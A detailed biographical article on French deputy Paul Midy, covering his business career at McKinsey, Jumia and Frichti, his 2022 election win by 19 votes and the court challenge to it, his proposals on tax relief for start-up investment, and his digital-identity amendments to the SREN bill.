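# Paul Midy: career from consulting and start-ups to deputy for Essonne

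## Education, consulting and start-ups, to 2018

Paul Midy (born 25 January 1983) is a French engineer, former start-up executive and politician. Since June 2022 he has represented the fifth constituency of Essonne, a department south of Paris, in the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament. Before that he ran the party organisation of Emmanuel Macron, France's president since 2017. Earlier, he spent seven years at the consulting firm McKinsey, a little over two at the African e-commerce group Jumia, and about six months at Frichti, a Paris company that cooked and delivered meals.

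### Parliament and party names

The National Assembly has 577 deputies, each elected from a single constituency. A candidate wins in the first round with more than half of the votes cast, if those votes also equal at least a quarter of registered voters. Most seats go to a second round a week later, between the two leading candidates and anyone else whose votes reached 12.5% of registered voters. The candidate with the most votes then wins. A term lasts five years unless the president dissolves the Assembly early, as Macron did in June 2024.

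Much of the detailed work on a bill happens in committee, which picks one of its members as rapporteur to examine the text, propose changes and give an opinion on amendments. On a large bill, a general rapporteur coordinates several rapporteurs. Deputies can ask a minister a "question to the government", a short oral question in a public sitting. They must file a declaration of interests, which lists their jobs, posts and shareholdings, with the HATVP, France's authority for transparency in public life. Two of Midy's declarations, from September 2024 and November 2025, are the best evidence for several of the dates below.

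Macron founded his party as En Marche in 2016. It became La République en Marche (LREM) in 2017 and Renaissance in 2022, and its parliamentary group has been called Ensemble pour la République (EPR) since 2024. In 2017 the party recruited parliamentary candidates much as a company might recruit staff, by inviting online applications. It received more than 13,500 for 577 candidacies, according to Prospect's *The startup president*.

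### Engineering school, a first firm and McKinsey

Midy comes from Fontainebleau, a town south-east of Paris. OpenSanctions' *Paul Midy*, an entry in a database of people in public office, lists him at the Lycée Henri-IV in Paris from 2000 to 2003, the École polytechnique from 2003 to 2007 and Columbia University in New York from 2006 to 2007. The entry draws on Wikidata, which volunteers edit, so the years are not certain, but they fit the usual path. Henri-IV is a selective state school that also runs the two-year preparatory classes for the entrance examinations of France's elite colleges. Polytechnique, on the Saclay plateau in Essonne, is the most prestigious engineering school among those colleges. Its students often spend their fourth year at a university abroad, which would explain the overlap with Columbia. Midy's degree there was a master's in applied mathematics.

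In the leaflet for his 2022 election campaign, Midy (2022) wrote that he had been a student and then a teacher at Polytechnique, and that he had created his first company, a small IT services firm, in nearby Orsay. He gave neither its name nor its dates, and his official and press biographies do not supply them. Its size, its customers and what became of it are also unknown. There is little reason to think it was SMBL Group, whose unpaid president Midy declared in 2024 that he had been from January 2016 to February 2018. Nothing ties SMBL to Orsay or to IT services, and those dates cover almost exactly his time at Jumia, long after his student years. The account of the first firm rests on the leaflet, which was addressed to voters in the constituency where he says he founded it, though that is no reason to disbelieve it.

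From 2007 to 2014 Midy worked at McKinsey, the American management consultancy, and rose to associate partner, the rank below partner. He worked mostly for the public sector in France and Africa, according to Progressive Governance's *Paul Midy* (2021), a speaker biography for a political conference. The biography doesn't list his clients or projects, an unfortunate omission because critics held his McKinsey years against him in 2022.

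It is unclear what Midy did immediately after McKinsey. Short accounts of his career go straight from there to Jumia, but the first Jumia post he declared began in January 2016, which leaves at least a year without a known job. He may already have been working for the group in another role, because the form required him to list only paid work from the five years before the declaration, and he had already included work from before that period.

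### Jumia

Jumia began in 2012 as a joint venture between Rocket Internet, a German company that builds start-ups, and the telecoms group Millicom, according to PhocusWire's *Jovago rebrands to Jumia Travel*. Until 2016 the parent company was called Africa Internet Group, and each of its companies had its own brand. In February 2016 the insurer AXA invested €75 million, reportedly at a valuation above one billion dollars, which made the group Africa's first "unicorn" (a private start-up worth at least that much). Goldman Sachs led a further round of $326 million in March.

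The group then renamed its companies after its best-known brand. TravelDailyNews reported that the food-delivery service HelloFood became Jumia Food and the property site Lamudi became Jumia House. Jovago, the hotel-booking site Midy ran, had opened in 2013 and became Jumia Travel.

Online travel was a difficult business in these markets. *Jumia Travel in Africa* (2018), a scholarly analysis of the company's business in Côte d'Ivoire, takes as its starting point the strong barriers to e-commerce in sub-Saharan Africa and a view of tourism as non-essential. The study describes the business model from desk research and does not test its profitability. Nigeria was also in recession when Midy gave an interview in September 2016 for *Jumia, far beyond retail marketing* (Tokede, 2016). He said that, with inflation at 17%, Jumia Travel was charging less than it had the year before. It had arranged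 with hotel managers to hold prices down and accepted that its commission, a percentage of each booking, would be smaller. He expected to make this up in volume: "What we do is the game of numbers." He added that companies in the Jumia group planned for the next ten years rather than for profit at the end of the year.

Jumia Travel was also constrained by its customers' phones. Three quarters of mobile connections in sub-Saharan Africa were on slow 2G networks, and many customers had cheap handsets and limited data. The company therefore built a progressive web app, a website that behaves like an installed app but needs no download from an app store. Google's developer site, web.dev, published the results in *Jumia sees 33% increase in conversion rate, 12X more users on PWA*, with Midy speaking for the company. The conversion rate, the share of visitors who complete a transaction, rose by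 a third. The web app used a fifth as much data as the company's native apps and had twelve times as many users. Google chose this success story to promote the technology, but the figures are specific.

The number of hotels on the site also grew. At the time of the renaming, it listed 25,000 in Africa and some 200,000 elsewhere, according to PhocusWire. By 2017 it listed 30,000 in Africa and 300,000 worldwide, according to BusinessDay's *…hits 300,000 hotels across the world and 30,000 in Africa*. In February 2017 the company added domestic and international flights on airlines including Arik Air and Emirates, according to Vanguard's *Jumia Travel launches domestic, international flight services* (2017).

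It is unclear whether the bet on volume worked, because a hotel can be listed on a booking site without selling a room through it, and the company's statements from these years give no bookings, revenue or profit for the travel business. The closest available figures are for the whole group. In 2018 Jumia had revenue of €131 million, up 38.9%, and lost €170 million after tax, according to the stock-market prospectus that Sagaci Research (2019) summarised. These figures suggest that Jumia put growth ahead of profit, as Midy had described. But 63% of the revenue came from selling goods, which was not his department, and he had left by the spring of that year. Jumia Travel did not last, and in late 2019 its website began to redirect to a competitor, Travelstart, according to Techpoint Africa's *Jumia becomes smaller as Jumia Travel is said to be taken over*.

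Sources disagree about Midy's job title during his last year at the group. He declared that he was chief executive "Travel" from January 2016 to March 2017, then chief executive "Travel One" until March 2018. But the company named his successor at Jumia Travel, Joe Falter of Jumia Food, only in September 2017. Midy was leaving for "a different position in the larger Jumia Group", according to ATCNews' *Jumia Travel gets new CEO* (2017). Press accounts of his career describe him as the group's chief marketing officer from 2017, a title he did not declare.

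A fourth title for Midy appeared in March 2018, when the group launched Jumia One, an Android app for buying phone credit, paying electricity and television bills and reaching the other Jumia services. Nairametrics' *Jumia launches Jumia one app* (2018) introduced him as chief executive of the "new company" behind it. ITWeb, covering the same launch, wrongly called him chief executive of Jumia; the co-founders Sacha Poignonnec and Jeremy Hodara ran the group. Four days later Technext (2018) quoted Kushal Dutta as managing director of Jumia One.

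"Travel One" is most likely shorthand for two jobs, first Jumia Travel and then Jumia One, with the marketing post between or alongside them. Midy's contract may have changed more than his work in March 2017. From that month he listed a different employer within the group, Jumia Facilities Management Services LLC, and his monthly pay roughly doubled. He declared €37,158 net for the opening months of 2017 under the old employer and €251,481 for the rest of the year under the new one. He converted the later sums at the exchange rate on the day of the declaration, so they are approximate. He left in the month Jumia One launched, so he can have had little influence on how it fared.

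In the 2022 leaflet, Midy told voters that he had headed companies such as Frichti and Jumia, though at Jumia he had headed only parts of the group.

### Frichti

Unlike a booking site, which owns no hotels, Frichti cooked its food in its own central kitchen and delivered it with its own fleet. Julia Bijaoui and Quentin Vacher founded the company in 2015, and it had raised €43 million in three rounds by the end of 2017, according to figures in *Frichti*, a page by Alven, one of its investors. Midy joined in April 2018 as *directeur général*. Press accounts translate this as chief executive, but in many French companies the holder ranks below a president, so the title alone does not prove that he had final authority.

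He declared the job as ending in October 2018, with net pay of €81,380. In mid-September the press was still presenting him as the start-up's new recruit. Neither he nor the company appears to have explained the departure in public. His first paid post at the party began in March 2019, about five months later, so he did not leave to start work there. He may already have had politics in mind, he may have fallen out with the company, or there may have been another reason, but no evidence favours any of these.

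No results at Frichti can fairly be credited to Midy either. Six months is a short time at a company with kitchens to run, and no published figures isolate the period. Frichti's later troubles have even less to do with him, since he left almost five years before its takeover in September 2023. The delivery company Gorillas bought Frichti in 2022, according to Businesscoot. It went into receivership in March 2023, and the rival that took it over that September, La Belle Vie, kept only 168 of its 400 employees, as the deputy Danielle Simonnet told the labour minister in a written question (Simonnet, in *Liquidation de la plateforme de livraison Frichti*).

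### The Jumia shares

Midy kept a stake in Jumia, his former employer. Skift's *Jumia IPO Highlights Africa’s Shifting Online Travel Ecosystem* reported that the company went public in New York in April 2019 and raised $196 million. His shares therefore have a daily market price, and he has declared the same number of them twice at very different values.

| Declaration signed | Shares | Declared value | Date of valuation | Price per share |
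|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | 10,576 | €47,233 ($52,245) | 2 September 2024 | $4.94 |
| 5 November 2025 | 10,576 | €118,366 ($127,758) | 1 August 2024 | $12.08 |

The later declaration gives the holding more than twice the value stated a year earlier, but Midy used an older share price than in the first declaration, so the difference is not evidence that the holding gained value over that year. The price's date, 1 August 2024, looks like an error for August 2025, but his conversion implies a rate of about 1.08 dollars to the euro, which fits the summer of 2024 and not the autumn of 2025, when the euro stood near 1.15. The form asks for shareholdings at the date of election, and he may have chosen 1 August because it is the closer of the two dates to his re-election in July 2024. The figures show a fall of 59% within about a month, and neither is the value of the shares in November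 2025.

Midy's stake in Jumia is small, but he gains if the share price rises, and this has been true throughout his time as a deputy. He declared no income from the shares, and a holding of this size gives him no control over a group that raised $196 million in its flotation alone. His other nine listed shareholdings, all declared at zero euros, are investments under "Girardin industriel", a French tax scheme for people who finance business equipment in the overseas territories.

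According to HATVP, deputies declare their interests so that it can check that the declarations are complete and accurate, and prevent or end conflicts of interest. Declaring a shareholding does not in itself imply wrongdoing. Deputies also file a separate statement of their whole wealth at the start and end of a term, under the rules in HATVP's *Guide des declarations 2025* (2025). Midy would have a conflict only if one of his public decisions could affect Jumia. His later proposals on start-up taxation concerned young companies in France and do not obviously affect an African retailer listed in New York. A vote on the taxation of shares in general would affect him, as it would any deputy who owns shares.

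In November 2025 Midy declared that he had been an unpaid director of Jovago Myanmar Company Limited since January 2019, ten months after he left Jumia. Jovago is Jumia Travel's former name. He had not listed the post in September 2024 and did not explain why he added it.

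## Party manager and candidate, to the 2022 election

Midy started out in the Union for a Popular Movement (UMP), the centre-right party of Nicolas Sarkozy, president from 2007 to 2012. He was treasurer of its youth wing and later won a seat on the municipal council of Fontainebleau, according to a 2021 biography by Progressive Governance. The biography credits him with 15 years in politics, which puts his start at about 2006, when he was still a student. His first significant public act was a lawsuit.

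### The Huchon case

In March 2010 Jean-Paul Huchon, a Socialist, won a third term as president of Île-de-France, the region around Paris. His list took 56.69% of the second-round vote against 43.31% for the UMP's Valérie Pécresse. Ten days later Midy, then 27, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the whole election, reject Huchon's campaign accounts and bar him from standing for a year. The court published its decision without the parties' names, but *Financement des campagnes électorales et inéligibilité* (2011), an earlier ruling in the same case by the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, names Midy as a party.

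His complaint was that in the autumn of 2009 the region had filled metro and suburban railway stations with posters, four metres by three, about its new trains and tram lines and its help for jobs and training. French law forbids public authorities to advertise their own achievements in the six months before an election. The posters mentioned neither Huchon nor the election, and the region had run similar campaigns in earlier years, but the Conseil d'État (2011) ruled them illegal because they promoted the region's record instead of simply giving information. It also held that Huchon had benefited, as the outgoing president campaigning on the same themes, and put the benefit at about €1.5 million, or 45% of his legal spending limit.

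That was enough for the court to reject his accounts and set his state reimbursement at zero. Huchon had already tried to have the rules struck down but lost in April 2011 before the Conseil constitutionnel, where Midy's lawyers also appeared.

The court upheld the election except for one seat. Huchon's lead was far too large to be explained by the posters, but the last of the 209 seats in the proportional count would have gone to Pécresse's list if 124 of about three million voters had switched to it. The court annulled the award of that seat and left it vacant because it could not tell who would otherwise have won it.

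Huchon also escaped the ban, partly because the law had changed. On 14 April 2011, more than a year after the vote, parliament limited bans in such cases to fraud or particularly serious breaches. The court applied the new law because it was milder, and accepted that Huchon could reasonably have failed to see the posters as illegal campaign support. In an interview for *Elections régionales d'Ile-de-France* (Le Foll, 2011), the public-law specialist Jean-Louis Vasseur said Huchon would probably have found it harder to escape the ban under the older law, which would have required him to prove his good faith.

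Midy asked the court to order Huchon to pay back money he had already received, but the court refused, saying that an election judge has no power to do so. Some later accounts wrongly report that it ordered the repayment. Midy proved the breach, which cost Huchon the reimbursement, but Midy did not obtain the ban or a new election.

### From Fontainebleau to Macron's party

The dates of Midy's time on the Fontainebleau council are uncertain. He reportedly served briefly, in opposition to his former party. That opposition fits the council elected in March 2014 better than the one elected in 2008, because in 2010 and 2011 he was still fighting a case that could have benefited the UMP. A full term would have lasted until 2020. He had a job at Jumia by January 2016, which might explain an early departure, but that is a guess.

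Accounts also differ on whether he joined Macron's party in 2016 or 2017. One describes him as "rejoining" in 2017, which would explain both dates if he had let an earlier membership lapse. Either way, he did not take his first paid party post until March 2019.

That month he became deputy director general of LREM. He left in January 2020 and returned in March as director general, a job he held until July 2022. Stanislas Guerini, a deputy from Paris, was the party's political leader for most of this time. Midy was the senior salaried manager under him, responsible for the organisation that supported candidates and members.

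It is hard to judge how well Midy did the job. He was director general when LREM won no region in mainland France in the June 2021 regional elections and when Macron was re-elected in April 2022, but these results are little evidence of how well the party's staff performed. Ten days before the regional vote, he was on the programme of the Progressive Governance conference for a session on campaigning during the Covid-19 pandemic, which indicates only what he was working on.

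Midy declared net pay from the party of €114,875 for 2021, his only full calendar year as director general, and €64,890 for 2022, up to July. The monthly rate is about the same in both years, so he seems to have stayed on the payroll while he ran for parliament, unless the 2022 figure includes a leaving payment.

### The job at "ABG"

Midy declared that he was campaign director for "ABG" from January to March 2020, between his two party posts. Another of his declarations published by HATVP has the same entry, and neither gives the employer's full name.

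It was very probably Benjamin Griveaux's campaign for mayor of Paris. Griveaux, a former government spokesman, was LREM's first choice for the March 2020 election, according to Wikipedia's *2020 Paris municipal election*. The last two letters match his initials, and the "A" could stand for "association". Midy has also declared that he has been the unpaid president of a body called "APM" since March 2022, and its name seems to follow the same pattern with his own initials.

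His pay is also consistent with this. As deputy director general he earned about €7,600 net a month. At that rate, the €5,036 he received from LREM in January 2020 would cover about two thirds of that month, and the €15,111 from ABG would cover the next two months, to just after the first round on 15 March.

Griveaux withdrew in mid-February and Agnès Buzyn, the health minister, replaced him. That same month Midy became ABG's unpaid secretary general, a position he held until July 2023. A campaign body with no candidate would still have had affairs to wind up, though three years is a long time for that. No document gives ABG's full name, so its identification as Griveaux's campaign body remains an inference.

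If this is right, Midy had already worked against Cédric Villani, his future opponent. Villani, a mathematician and LREM deputy, had wanted the party's nomination in Paris and ran without it. LREM expelled him in January 2020, the month Midy took the campaign job.

### The McKinsey dispute

On 17 March 2022, less than a month before the presidential election, the French Senate published a report on the state's use of private consultants. In a written question to the prime minister, *Omniprésence des cabinets de conseil au sein des ministères*, the deputy Marie-France Lorho (2022) cited the report's estimate that the state had spent at least €1 billion on consulting in 2021. She compared this with the figure of €145 million that a minister had given the Senate inquiry, which covered only strategy advice.

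McKinsey became the symbol of the affair. The government had hired the firm in December 2020 to advise on the logistics of its Covid-19 vaccination campaign, which at first lagged behind the rest of Europe. It paid McKinsey €4 million and other consultancies €7 million, according to Quartz's *Macron could be in trouble for hiring McKinsey to help run France* (2022). Four days before the first round of the presidential election, the financial prosecutor announced a preliminary investigation into the role of consulting firms. Macron denied any wrongdoing, and his spokesperson promised to cut spending on outside consultants by 15%.

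Press coverage presented Midy as a link between McKinsey and LREM. The World Socialist Web Site (2022), a Trotskyist news site, put him first in a list of "extensive ties" between the two. It wrongly called him the party's deputy director, two years after his promotion, and a McKinsey partner from 2007 to 2014, though he never rose above associate partner. More importantly, it did not connect him with any particular contract or decision. In the mainstream press, *Marianne* in March and *Le Figaro* in May both profiled him under headlines that included "from McKinsey to LREM". *Marianne*'s headline added that he attracted criticism and "fantasmes" (wild imaginings).

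This is weak evidence of favouritism. Midy left McKinsey in 2014, two years before Macron founded the party, and a party's director general does not award ministries' contracts. But critics could fairly point to a wider pattern of people moving between the firm and Macron's circle. Midy was a good example, because much of his consulting had been for the public sector.

Midy did not reply to the criticism in his election leaflets. In the first, he described himself as an "entrepreneur" and listed Polytechnique, his small firm in Orsay, Frichti and Jumia. The leaflet showed that he was Macron's candidate, but it left out McKinsey, where he had worked longest, and his current job running Macron's party. A leaflet has little space, but these were the two parts of his career then under attack.

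### The contest with Villani

The fifth constituency of Essonne covers the north-west corner of the department, including Orsay, Gif-sur-Yvette, Les Ulis and much of the Saclay plateau with its universities and laboratories. Its elections have often been close. The right won the seat by 118 votes in 1997 and by 200 in 2007.

Villani suited the place well, having won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2010. He had taken the seat for LREM in 2017 with 69% of the second-round vote, but in 2022 he defended it for NUPES, an alliance of left-wing and green parties led by Jean-Luc Mélenchon. Its common programme included a monthly minimum wage of €1,500, retirement at 60, a freeze on the prices of essential goods and state planning of the ecological transition.

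Midy's first leaflet focused mostly on national policy, with six proposals from Macron's camp. They included continued caps on gas and electricity prices, an electric car to rent for under €100 a month and 700,000 home renovations a year. His local priorities were to protect the plateau's farmland, improve bus and cycle routes, watch over the planned Paris-Saclay hospital and bring the state, universities, companies and residents together to settle practical problems. His running mate, Florence Noirot, was a local councillor who had lived in the area for more than 20 years. Her local ties helped Midy, who was connected to the area mainly through his student years and his first company.

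For the second round, Midy replaced the six proposals with an attack on Mélenchon. He wrote that a vote for Villani was above all a vote for Mélenchon as prime minister. The argument was reasonable, since Mélenchon had asked the country to elect him prime minister by giving NUPES a majority.

In the leaflet's letter to voters, Midy wrote that choosing Mélenchon meant leaving Europe and NATO. The comparison printed alongside it referred instead to a "disguised" exit from Europe and withdrawal from NATO's integrated command. The second claim about NATO is much milder, because France stayed in the alliance throughout its four decades outside that command. NUPES proposed to disobey EU rules that conflicted with its programme while remaining in the Union. The leaflet also warned of an end to nuclear power, a sensitive subject in a constituency with a large nuclear research centre.

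Villani led the first round on 12 June by 2,981 votes. A week later he lost by 19.

| Candidate | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cédric Villani (NUPES) | 14,830 | 18,668 | +3,838 |
| Paul Midy (LREM) | 11,849 | 18,687 | +6,838 |
| Michel Bournat (Les Républicains, centre-right) | 6,222 | | |
| Christophe Debon (Rassemblement National, far right) | 2,774 | | |
| Denise Barbarat (Reconquête, far right) | 1,497 | | |
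| Others | 1,645 | | |
| All valid votes | 38,817 | 37,355 | −1,462 |

Right-wing voters moving to Midy must be a large part of the explanation, but the totals show that it cannot be all of it. Orenstein (2022), in *Cédric Villani, Fields Medalist 2010, Misses Re-election By a Hair*, argued for this explanation the morning after the vote, reasoning that the third- and fourth-placed candidates were both from the right and that LREM was closer to their voters than NUPES was.

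If each finalist kept all his first-round voters, Midy needed 6,838 new votes. Bournat had received only 6,222 in the first round, so even if all his voters had switched to Midy, at least 616 more votes had to come from the far right, the minor candidates or people who had not cast a valid vote a week earlier. The number was surely higher, since some of Bournat's voters will have stayed at home or cast a blank ballot.

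Villani needed 3,838 more votes. Winning over every minor candidate's voters would still have left him 2,193 short. The rest had to come from voters on the right or far right who preferred him to Macron's candidate, or from people who had not voted in the first round. The constituency totals can't show which.

Turnout could have affected the result even though it hardly changed, from 57.57% to 56.89%, because many people may have stayed at home while a similar number turned out for the first time. Orenstein ruled out such an effect because the total was stable. Blank and spoiled ballots also rose from about 600 to about 1,600, and the later figure was more than 80 times the winning margin. If ten of Midy's voters had switched to Villani, the result would have been reversed.

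### The challenge to the result

On 30 June Nilo Schwencke, a voter in the constituency, asked the Conseil constitutionnel, which judges disputes over parliamentary elections, to annul Midy's election. Midy had himself contested Huchon's election as a voter.

Schwencke's main allegation was that 80 voters' signatures differed between the two rounds, which would suggest that someone else had voted in their place. Voters in France sign a register in ink beside their names, and only that signature proves that they voted. Midy led by 19 votes, so a fraction of the 80 would have been enough to change the result.

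In *Décision n° 2022-5824 AN* (2022), the Conseil constitutionnel compared the registers and found significant differences in only nine cases. One voter had used a proxy in the first round, which officials had failed to note on the register. Another had signed once with her family name and once with her married name. The other seven formally confirmed that they had voted in person and signed both times, which left no irregular votes.

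Schwencke also claimed that officials had wrongly rejected four ballots for Villani. The court did not need to decide whether they had, because four more votes would only have reduced Midy's lead to 15. Even if it had also deducted all nine votes with doubtful signatures from Midy's total, he would have won by six. The court dismissed the case on 2 December 2022. The national commission that audits campaign spending had corrected and approved Midy's accounts in October.

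On the same day the court annulled an election in the first constituency of Charente, in south-western France, where Thomas Mesnier had beaten René Pilato by 24 votes. Most of the signature differences that Pilato alleged also proved unconvincing or had an innocent explanation. But in *Décision n° 2022-5784 AN* (2022), the Conseil constitutionnel counted 18 votes with significant, unexplained differences in signature. It added eight votes for which the voter had signed between the boxes for the two rounds, making it unclear which round the signature was for, and one cast by a person without a valid proxy. It subtracted all 27 from Mesnier's total, which was more than his lead. Midy's lead was five votes smaller than Mesnier's, but the court found no votes to subtract from it.

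## First term: start-up finance and digital law, 2022 to 2024

Midy took on the two main assignments of his first term in 2023. In January the prime minister asked him how to bring more private money into young companies, and by September he was general rapporteur of a government bill on online safety and digital markets.

The Assembly sent that bill to a special committee, set up to examine only that text. Midy was already the committee's general rapporteur when it questioned the digital minister on 19 September 2023, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission spéciale* (2023). In March 2024 he was also a rapporteur of the joint committee in which deputies and senators negotiated a final version. Deputies also sit on one of eight permanent committees, but the papers on the bill do not mention which one he sat on. He submitted a tax amendment to the finance committee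 in October 2023, which a deputy can do without being a member.

From September 2022 to June 2024, Midy had an unpaid seat on the National Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique), which advises the government on digital policy. He reported these dates in both of his declarations to HATVP. Macron dissolved the Assembly in June 2024, so Midy probably held the seat as a deputy and lost it because of the dissolution.

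### The report on investment

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne gave Midy his assignment by a decree of 12 January 2023. It covered start-ups, innovative small companies and growing small companies, and was meant to find a way to keep one of Macron's campaign promises, according to France Angels' *Propositions pour un soutien efficace à l'investissement privé dans les startups françaises* (2023). France Angels, the federation of business angels (people who invest their own money in young companies), wanted a tax break large enough to change investors' behaviour and looser rules on investing in unlisted shares.

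In May 2023, before delivering his report to the government in June, Midy told The Big Whale (2023), a news site on digital assets, that people who financed innovation would get tax reductions of between 30% and 50%. The report's remedies suggest that the obstacles he had in mind were the cost of research staff, the difficulty of raising money from individuals, the long wait for tax credits and the small share of public contracts that go to new suppliers.

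Most of the plan built on an existing status, the *jeune entreprise innovante* (JEI, "young innovative company"). Its main benefit is relief from employers' social charges on research staff, and a company had to devote at least 15% of its spending to research to qualify. In late 2023 France Angels summarised what the 2024 finance bill had taken from the report so far:

- The research threshold for a JEI would fall from 15% to 10%, which France Angels expected to double the number of companies covered.
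- A new status would cover companies that spent only 5% to 10% on research but could show strong growth.
- Another would cover "breakthrough" companies, which would keep the JEI benefits for 12 years instead of eight.
- Public bodies could award these companies contracts of up to €100,000 without competitive tendering.

Individuals who bought new shares in the companies would get a reduction in their income tax.

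| Type of company | Rate | Ceiling on investment, one person | Ceiling, household | Tax saved on €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEI or growth company | 30% | €75,000 | €150,000 | €3,000 |
| Breakthrough company | 50% | €50,000 | €100,000 | €5,000 |

Someone who invests €10,000 in a JEI therefore gets €10,000 worth of shares for €7,000 after tax, and loses €7,000 if the company fails. The older relief for investment in small companies, at its ordinary rate of 18%, would have saved €1,800. Investors must owe enough income tax to use the reduction, so the scheme is of little use to people on modest incomes.

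A €50,000 cap on the total reduction over five years made the ceilings less generous than they look. A couple who invested the full €150,000 in a JEI in the first year would save €45,000 and have only €5,000 of relief left for the next four years.

Midy had asked for more in *Amendement n° I-CF2558* (2023), which he proposed with 22 colleagues. It included the same two main rates, 30% and 50%, but added a 50% rate on the first €1,000 invested in a growth company, so that investing €10,000 there would have saved €3,200. It would also have let a couple save up to €100,000. The finance committee rejected the amendment, but the finance act still included both main rates.

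The act set a less favourable research threshold than the one in France Angels' summary. It kept the 15% rule for a JEI, so companies below that level could qualify only by proving that they were growing fast. The social security budget for 2025 then raised the threshold to 20%, higher than it had been before Midy wrote his report.

France Angels expected the measures to bring in up to €500 million of extra investment in the first year and create 30,000 to 50,000 jobs over five years. It gave no calculation for these figures, and its members stood to benefit from the measures. If individuals supplied the whole €500 million and claimed 30%, the state would give up €150 million in tax. It would also lose tax on investments that people would have made anyway. The only saving France Angels listed came from ending the JEI's exemption from corporation tax, which it said had played only a marginal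 role.

Midy can fairly be criticised for settling on higher rates without the state's own assessment of how well the lower ones had worked. Ministers asked the finance inspectorate to evaluate the existing relief, which dated from 1994, on 9 June 2023, after he had announced the new rates. Auberger, Bayle and Vincent-Galtié (2023) delivered their report, *Évaluation des réductions d'impôt sur le revenu Madelin pour l'investissement des particuliers*, in October, when deputies were already considering the new scheme.

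Midy also wanted the state to pay the research tax credit immediately, instead of after one year for young innovative companies and three years for others. This was not adopted, and the finance ministry was still undecided in late 2023. The government considered making companies give up a separate innovation tax credit in return for the new benefits, but dropped the idea.

### The digital bill

The bill to secure and regulate the digital space, known as SREN from its French initials, adapted French law to two EU regulations. The Digital Services Act governs how online platforms deal with illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act limits the market power of the largest technology companies. The bill also added separate French measures. The Senate passed it before it reached the Assembly in July 2023.

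The law as enacted requires pornographic sites to check their visitors' ages. According to the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2024-449 du 21 mai 2024* (2024), a site that ignores the technical standard for these checks risks a fine of €150,000 or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and twice that for a repeat offence. Hosting companies must remove child sexual abuse images within 24 hours of the authorities reporting them.

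*Promulgation de la loi visant à sécuriser et réguler l'espace numérique (SREN)* (info.gouv.fr, 2024) lists other measures. A court can ban someone convicted of online hate or harassment from social media for six months, or a year for a repeat offence. People who make harmful deepfakes, especially sexual ones, face up to three years in prison and a €75,000 fine. The law also limits how cloud-computing companies can lock in their customers.

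Little of this was Midy's personal work, since the bill was the government's and four other deputies examined its separate themes (Midy, Clapot and colleagues, 2023, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale*, title page). As general rapporteur, he spoke for the committee on the bill as a whole. The changes that were clearly his own concerned digital identity, an electronic counterpart to the identity card that lets people prove who they are online.

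In *Amendement n° CS899* (2023), which the special committee adopted, Midy set the state a target for 80% of French people to have a digital identity by January 2027, and nearly all by 2030. He said the share was then 10%. A companion proposal, *Amendement n° CS900* (2023), required the government to report within six months on how it could meet these targets.

Deputies from both left and right objected that a target of nearly 100% take-up amounted to compulsion. Midy replied that 97% of French people have an identity card although the law does not require one. His *Amendement n° 1056* (2023) proposed instead that everyone should have access to a free digital identity by 2027, and that 80% should have one. Erwan Balanant, from the centrist party allied with Macron's, proposed deleting the 80% target, and the chamber did so against Midy's advice. The article then passed by 53 votes to 36,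 with the promise of access intact.

The Assembly passed the bill at first reading on 17 October 2023. The joint committee reported in March 2024, and deputies approved the final text on 10 April. Eight days later, Panot (2024) challenged it in *Recours au Conseil constitutionnel* on behalf of La France insoumise, Mélenchon's party. The Constitutional Council struck out several provisions on 17 May, including a new offence of online insult, and Macron signed the rest on 21 May. The government's summary of the law does not mention digital identity.

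### Linking accounts to a verified identity

The target was the first stage of Midy's three-stage plan to link social media accounts to real people whom the authorities could identify, while letting users keep their pseudonyms.

For the second stage, Midy (2023) proposed in *Amendement n° 871 (Rect)* that social networks be required to offer certified accounts from January 2025. In the chamber, he gave the example of a pseudonymous account called Paulo91. Its owner would ask an approved outside body, such as the state's France Identité app, to certify it. The app would confirm to Facebook that a real person was behind the account, without sharing the owner's identity card, and supply a code that Facebook could store but not read. If Paulo91 harassed someone, a judge could order the authorities to decipher the code and find the owner's name.

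Certification would be voluntary at this stage. Certified accounts would carry a badge, and their owners could choose to see only posts from other certified accounts, which Midy presented as a way to avoid bots.

In the third stage, *Amendement n° 874 (Rect)* (Midy, Plassard and colleagues, 2023) would have required certification for every new account from January 2027, except private accounts with a limited reach. People with exempt accounts could read all public content but might not be able to share messages beyond their friends. In the chamber, Midy described the rule more broadly, as covering all accounts with a few exceptions.

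Midy argued that the main cause of online violence was that people feel anonymous and so think nothing will happen to them. He cited a schoolgirl named Lindsay, who had killed herself after online bullying, and Manon Lanza, whom thousands of people had harassed after an accident in a motor race. In support, he named the psychologist John Suler and two French researchers, Arnaud Mercier and François Jost, but did not describe their findings. He also cited a vote by viewers of a television talk show, which is poor evidence of public opinion.

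Midy wanted to apply the rules of the physical world online. He said that people don't have to wear name badges in the street, but must give their names if the police stop them. Similarly, drivers don't paint their names on their cars, but each car has a number plate. When he added that customers had to show identification to get a telephone line, several deputies immediately called out that this was not always true.

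Midy accepted that real anonymity hardly exists online. According to his amendment, investigators can trace about half of offenders through their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Both sides of the debate used this figure but disagreed about why the other half go untraced. Naïma Moutchou, a lawyer and one of his supporters, blamed uncooperative platforms and technical obstacles, such as a suspect living in Panama. The Socialist Arthur Delaporte blamed a lack of investigators. He said the consumer-protection authority had sent Meta, Facebook's owner, only five data requests in the previous year.

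The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also undercut Midy's argument, calling it "obviously false" that the authorities needed digital identity to find offenders, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du jeudi 5 octobre 2023* (2023). He said that, without any such system, courts had quickly jailed many people for online offences connected with that summer's riots. Certification might still help in harder cases, but only if police and prosecutors followed up complaints, and Midy's amendments gave them no more staff. The amendments also did not specify how a foreigner without a French digital identity would open an account.

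The privacy objections were partly about trust. Ségolène Amiot of La France insoumise cited recent thefts of data from the state employment agency and from hospitals. Her colleague Jean-François Coulomme asked what Marine Le Pen, the far-right leader, might do with the system as president. Midy replied that, with the code, the platforms would not know who their users were, and the authorities could find out only within a legal procedure. This deals well with the fear of handing identity cards to Facebook, but does much less to reassure people who fear the state, since the authorities would have the means to identify nearly every certified user.

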